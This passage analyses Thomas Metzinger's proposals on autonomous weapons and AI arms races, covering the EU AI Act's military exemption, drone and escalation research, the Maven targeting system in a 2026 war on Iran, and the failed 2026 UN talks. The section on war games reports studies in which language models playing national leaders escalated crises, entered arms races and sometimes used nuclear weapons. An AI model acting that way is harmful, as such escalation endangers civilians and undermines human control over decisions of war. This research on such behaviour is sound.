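On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out options for future law. Two months later Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and a fellow member of the group, criticised it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the Commission had ignored its own experts and that the few ethicists among them had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They counted autonomous weapons among the White Paper's two main omissions, and argued that the EU would quickly abandon its promises of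 human oversight and real-time intervention if it entered an AI arms race.

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh suspected the arms industry and asked whether it had successfully intervened. The German version of their article, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, is more pointed than the English one. In it, they write that the elected representatives of Europe's citizens expect a binding commitment that protects those citizens from the interests of the arms industry. The White Paper did mention the subject, in an introductory sentence that excluded military AI without giving a reason.

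In January 2021 the Parliament repeated its call for a ban on "killer robots" in a report on civilian and military AI. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* gives the vote as 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, a much smaller majority than in 2018. Members were voting on many other questions at the same time, so the smaller majority doesn't show that support for a ban had fallen.

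The Commission's proposal for the AI Act came three months later. That July, Metzinger discussed it in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for university teachers. He said autonomous weapons had been a major point of dispute in the expert group. Many members wanted to include restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He saw a new level of the arms race, above nuclear weapons, emerging between China and the United States, and called it a great historical question whether Europeans would now take part. He said the Parliament had made clear that Europe did not want to, but the draft law had disposed of the subject in a single sentence.

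Metzinger's phrase "above nuclear weapons" is ambiguous. He probably meant a layer of competition on top of the nuclear one, since no autonomous weapon in 2021 could destroy as much as a nuclear bomb. He did not explain how the two would affect each other.

When asked how this had come about, Metzinger said he thought it was a success of the arms lobby. In 2020 he had only asked whether the industry had intervened. He gave no evidence in the interview for the stronger claim, such as a meeting, a document or the name of a company. Airbus, which builds military aircraft as well as airliners, had a seat on the expert group, but the group did not write the law.

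The EU's treaties provide a simpler explanation. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The same treaty rules out legislative acts in the common foreign and security policy, which includes defence. The Commission based the AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise rules for the single market, and a ban on weapons for national armies would have been very hard to justify on that basis. The members who wanted to leave the matter to national governments therefore had a strong legal argument, whatever their motives. The Commission would probably have excluded military AI even if no arms company had contacted it.

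The treaties do not excuse all of the silence, though. The EU could set conditions for its own spending on autonomous weapons, even if it couldn't forbid a member state to build them. It did so in the European Defence Fund regulation, which it adopted in the same month that the draft AI Act appeared. The Commission could also have used the White Paper to urge governments towards the common position that the Parliament wanted. Lobbying might help explain why it did not, but so might the governments' wish to keep control of their armed forces.

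The draft AI Act exempted AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, widened the exemption to systems sold or used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. Its preamble bases the exemption mainly on the treaty article on national security and on the view that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

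The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. A program that picks out people in drone footage falls outside the Act as long as only armed forces use it, but has to meet the Act's requirements if the police start using it too. The Act does not define autonomous weapons. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) found no definition in anything the EU's legislative bodies had adopted since July 2023, and instead used the one in the Parliament's 2018 resolution.

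The Act addresses three other items on Metzinger and Bergmann's list. It prohibits harmful forms of social scoring, restricts live face recognition by the police in public places, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. These rules have exceptions, and it would be hard to prove that the workshops influenced them. But binding law now covers, at least in part, every item that Klöver and Fanta mention except the one about weapons.

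### Trustworthy technology as Europe's advantage

In the same interview, Metzinger conceded that industry had one good argument against high ethical standards, which was that innovative research would move to countries with lower standards and Europe would drive away investors and good scientists. He had made this argument himself in 2015 and 2018, and now the companies he wanted to regulate were making it. He said some of them openly threatened to leave.

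He nevertheless thought the basic European idea was exactly right. Europe had already lost the technological competition with China and the United States in several areas. But if people could not trust their technology on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology could set Europe apart and bring it forward again. He wanted to combine this idea with climate protection and the European Green Deal, the Commission's programme for a climate-neutral economy.

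This argument is somewhat persuasive for civilian products. A hospital may well pay more for a system whose decisions its doctors can check. In 2020 Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had also praised a proposal for compulsory checks before any company, wherever it is based, may sell certain AI systems in Europe. Such checks would make relocation less attractive.

But he had little confidence that companies would pursue this advantage on their own. He said the big European corporations were not serious about their ethics and used them as marketing and decoration. If customers cannot tell real standards from decoration, an honest company bears the cost of high standards without being rewarded for them. The advantage therefore depends on enforceable law, which the AI Act does not provide for weapons.

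Even with such a law, the argument would be much weaker for weapons. An army buys a drone to defeat other drones, and by Metzinger's own account, requiring an officer to approve every shot slows it down. Armies also pay for reliability because they don't want weapons that fire on their own troops, but a company can make a weapon more reliable without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

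## The 2022 revision and events up to December 2026

Metzinger revised the charter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022. The revised *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* keeps the five problem domains and the fifteen recommendations, but its passages on weapons are longer and gloomier.

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms race** | Prevent it from the start | Halt it "before it gathers real momentum" |
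| **Giving up human control** | Becomes rational | Seems rational |
| **Threshold for war** | Not mentioned | Autonomous weapons lower it |
| **Escalation** | Not mentioned | Machine decisions alone could escalate a conflict fast |
| **Purely defensive uses** | Fund them | Fund them, "if they are at all conceivable" |
| **Chances of success** | Small for the race to the bottom and the arms race | Unrealistic for most of the goals |

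The change from "becomes rational" to "seems rational" alters the argument, although Metzinger does not comment on it and may have meant it only as a matter of style. The new wording fits a prisoner's dilemma less well than an assurance game, in which a state that delegates out of distrust may be mistaken. It therefore leaves more room for diplomacy.

The revision added the danger of fast escalation to the charter, though Metzinger had already spoken of a "military flash crash" in 2017. Other writers had also raised the danger by then. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article in favour of a ban, lists arms races and escalation among the strategic objections and cites a 2017 paper by Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer. Its preferred argument is that humans should always make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, because this is harder to answer by improving the technology. Metzinger's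 additions are predictions, so evidence can count against them.

Metzinger's doubt about defensive uses creates a problem for his own programme. *Fifteen Recommendations* proposed public funding for defensive autonomy without expressing that doubt. If no purely defensive uses exist, there is nothing for Recommendation 5 to fund, and the ban in Recommendation 4 covers almost every autonomous weapon that Europe could develop.

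### Proposals their author does not expect to succeed

In 2022 Metzinger wrote that it "would not be intellectually honest" to assume that most of his goals can be achieved, at least in a realistic time and with the necessary speed. He said this was particularly true of seven recommendations, three of which concern AI arms races and autonomous weapons: the Global AI Charter (2), the ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons (4) and the initiative against an arms race (6). He expected that undemocratic governments, financiers and industrial lobbyists would "almost certainly" prevent any serious global approach. The only evidence he cited was his own 2019 article on ethics washing, which is about the EU and contains little about what the US or Chinese government would accept.

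His list includes Recommendation 14, on training more ethicists, but not Recommendation 3, on reducing mistrust between states, which looks harder. He did not explain the selection.

Honesty of this kind is central to his philosophy. In *Der menschliche Geist scheint in der Klimakatastrophe seinen Meister gefunden zu haben*, Schouwink (2023) interviewed him about his book *Bewusstseinskultur* and his demand that people become "radically honest" with themselves about the climate crisis. Metzinger seems to have applied the same rule to his own charter.

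He said he published the recommendations anyway because a list of desirable goals may help to structure later debates. Another reason can be inferred from the end of the chapter, where he quotes the 2015 policy paper's principle that expensive precautions can be worth their cost even against an improbable risk, provided the stakes are high enough. The same reasoning applies to a precaution that will probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diplomatic initiative costs 100 million euros and has one chance in a thousand of preventing a war that would cost 500 billion. On average it would save 500 million euros, five times its cost.

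This is a good defence of Recommendation 6, because a failed initiative wastes little more than the diplomats' time. It does not apply to the European research ban, which could leave Europe weaker if nobody else follows. A policymaker needs to know which of the fifteen recommendations are worth adopting alone, since a goal that is good when everyone adopts it may be a bad guide for someone acting alone. Metzinger did not sort them this way. He asked what democracies should do when collective decisions are unrealistic and only "graded, and non-global forms" of cooperation remain, but he left the question open.

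Pessimism about an agreement could also make one less likely. In an assurance game, a government decides whether to hold back based on what it expects its rival to do, and a government that believes no agreement is possible has less reason to expect restraint.

Metzinger appears to have said little in public about arms races or weapons since then. His fullest comments on the American–Chinese race since 2018 are still those he gave to Forschung & Lehre in July 2021. In August 2022 he spoke with Dello-Iacovo (2022) about a moratorium on machines that can feel, in *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development*. *Das ist sozusagen ein Bug in der Evolution* (Stieler, 2025), a conversation in the German edition of Technology Review, dealt with death and religion. In *Pure Consciousness with Thomas Metzinger*, he talked about AI and suffering with the podcast host Hiott.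 Any comparison of his predictions with the events of these years therefore has to be made largely without his own commentary.

### Do autonomous weapons make war easier to start?

Metzinger gave no reason for his claim that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for entering a war. The usual argument is that a leader who sends machines risks fewer soldiers and so expects less opposition at home.

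No two states have yet fought a war mainly with autonomous weapons, so the best evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which also keep their crews out of danger. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through crisis scenarios with either drones or crewed aircraft. Earlier research had mostly concluded that drones make leaders more willing to start a conflict. Lin-Greenberg found that drones also limit escalation once a conflict has begun, because players who lost a drone retaliated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft.

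Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Drones therefore seem to make it easier to start a clash but less likely that the clash will escalate. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so Metzinger's claim is plausible for small clashes but unproven for wars. The restraint also depends on a person having time to notice that nobody died, and Trump had hours. A weapon that returns fire automatically would remove that pause, so the evidence that drones make escalation less likely might no longer apply.

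### Escalation in war games

The escalation Metzinger feared could begin with a single mistake. Suppose two fleets of armed drones patrol the same strait, each programmed to answer an attack with slightly more force than it received. One drone mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and fires. The other fleet fires back, the first fleet responds in turn, and both may be fully engaged before an officer on either side has understood the first shot.

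The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a war game similar to this case. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems in a crisis in East Asia, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The result supports Metzinger, but it comes from a single game with imaginary weapons, so it reflects what the players and designers thought such weapons would do.

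Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues later put language models in the place of political leaders in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, eight countries run by the same model interacted for fourteen simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them without any conflict. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and tended to enter arms races. In rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so most readily.

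Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive under a deadline.

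These alarming numbers don't show that armed drones would behave the same way. A language model playing a president reasons in words, turn by turn, and may treat the crisis as fiction, while the software in a drone does neither. The deadlines in Payne's games limited the number of turns, not the time for thought, so they did not test Metzinger's point about reaction time. All the models are now out of date, and neither experiment measured how people would have played the same games.

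*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did compare 214 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed overall but differed significantly in particular actions. Some of the aggression in these games may therefore come from the scenarios, or from the human writing on which companies train the models. The experiments give a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about war, but they are only indirect evidence about the drone fleets in the strait.

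Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, takes the danger of such "flash wars" seriously. But in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he rejected the term "arms race", arguing that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and that the real contest is over which armed forces can learn to use it. This is a fair objection to the idea of a spending race like that of the Cold War, but it is weaker against Metzinger, because an army can give up human control without spending much.

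Scharre thought a total ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely and called instead for "circuit breakers". An army could build these into its own machines, for example by programming a drone to withdraw after one exchange of fire and stay back until an officer renews its orders. A state would hesitate to accept such a limit if it made its drones lose battles, so circuit breakers face the same problem of competition as human control, though in a milder form.

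### Maven and the war on Iran

Military AI was used on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to propose targets to military staff.

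Maven makes recommendations and a person decides, so it is not an autonomous weapon in Metzinger's sense. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly ran inside the system, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

The value of that decision depends on the time and information behind it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had approved them all, the approval would have been a formality. Twenty officers sharing the work around the clock would each have had almost half an hour per target. Staff may also have examined many of the targets long before the war. The figure therefore doesn't establish that humans had lost control, and the public does not know how many people checked each strike or for how long.

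One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, human control failed even though a person made the decision, because people had the formal power to stop the strike and did not use it well.

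The case supports Schörnig's 2018 warning about hurried commanders more than it supports Metzinger's argument about faster enemy machines. Iran is not known to have had anything comparable to Maven, so the United States apparently chose this pace for its own advantage. A ban limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven.

### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

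The year's talks culminated in the CCW's review conference in Geneva, planned for 16 to 20 November. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked beforehand whether it would be another missed opportunity. An expert group had already adopted a much weakened report in September. Even so, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the Stop Killer Robots campaign's count midway through the conference.

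The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that promotes such rules, and is openly disappointed. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. On the Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave way step by step. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements in place of their "protocol". At about two in the morning the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

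JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. In Løvold's account, both countries weakened the draft during the week, while the objections reported from the last night came from Russia.

Metzinger was right to expect the international half of Recommendation 4 to fail for now, but his explanation, which blames financiers and industrial lobbyists, fits the events poorly. It failed that night because one government rejected a single verb and a rule let that government prevail over 98 others. His standard example of an arms race, between China and the United States, also leaves out Russia.

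Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. States did this after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in Ottawa the following year. The United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons looks possible with so many supporters. It would be one of the non-global forms of cooperation that Metzinger mentioned, but it would not bind the states whose arms race he feared most.

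Two broader initiatives came in the same month. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), Guterres asked all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight. The proposed framework is the closest thing yet to Metzinger's Global AI Charter.

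### Europe's choice to take part

Since Metzinger asked in 2021 whether Europeans would join the arms race, they have decided to build up military AI. The European Commission's defence white paper of March 2025 listed seven priority areas, including one that covers AI and another that covers drones. Two months later the member states approved up to 150 billion euros in EU loans for joint arms purchases, which can include both. The AI Act's military exemption and the European Defence Fund's limits on autonomous weapons still apply, but national governments decide what their own armies buy. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the EU has supported a two-tier approach that would prohibit those that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest.

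Supporters of this course argue that abstaining would leave Europe exposed, because Russia would keep developing autonomous weapons even if Europe stopped, and Europe could no longer be sure of American protection. In the war in Ukraine, jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that steers them over the last stretch without a link. An army that insisted on a live connection until impact would lose many of its drones. Jamming, which Metzinger did not consider, therefore adds to the pressure from speed to delegate control to software.

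This is a strong argument against a purely European version of Recommendation 4, but it does not justify unlimited autonomy. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has already chosen does not select its own target. Europe could buy such drones and still refuse weapons that search for victims by themselves. That distinction would be hard to enforce, and a long war would add pressure to abandon it.

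The landmine ban shows how strong that pressure can be. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined it.
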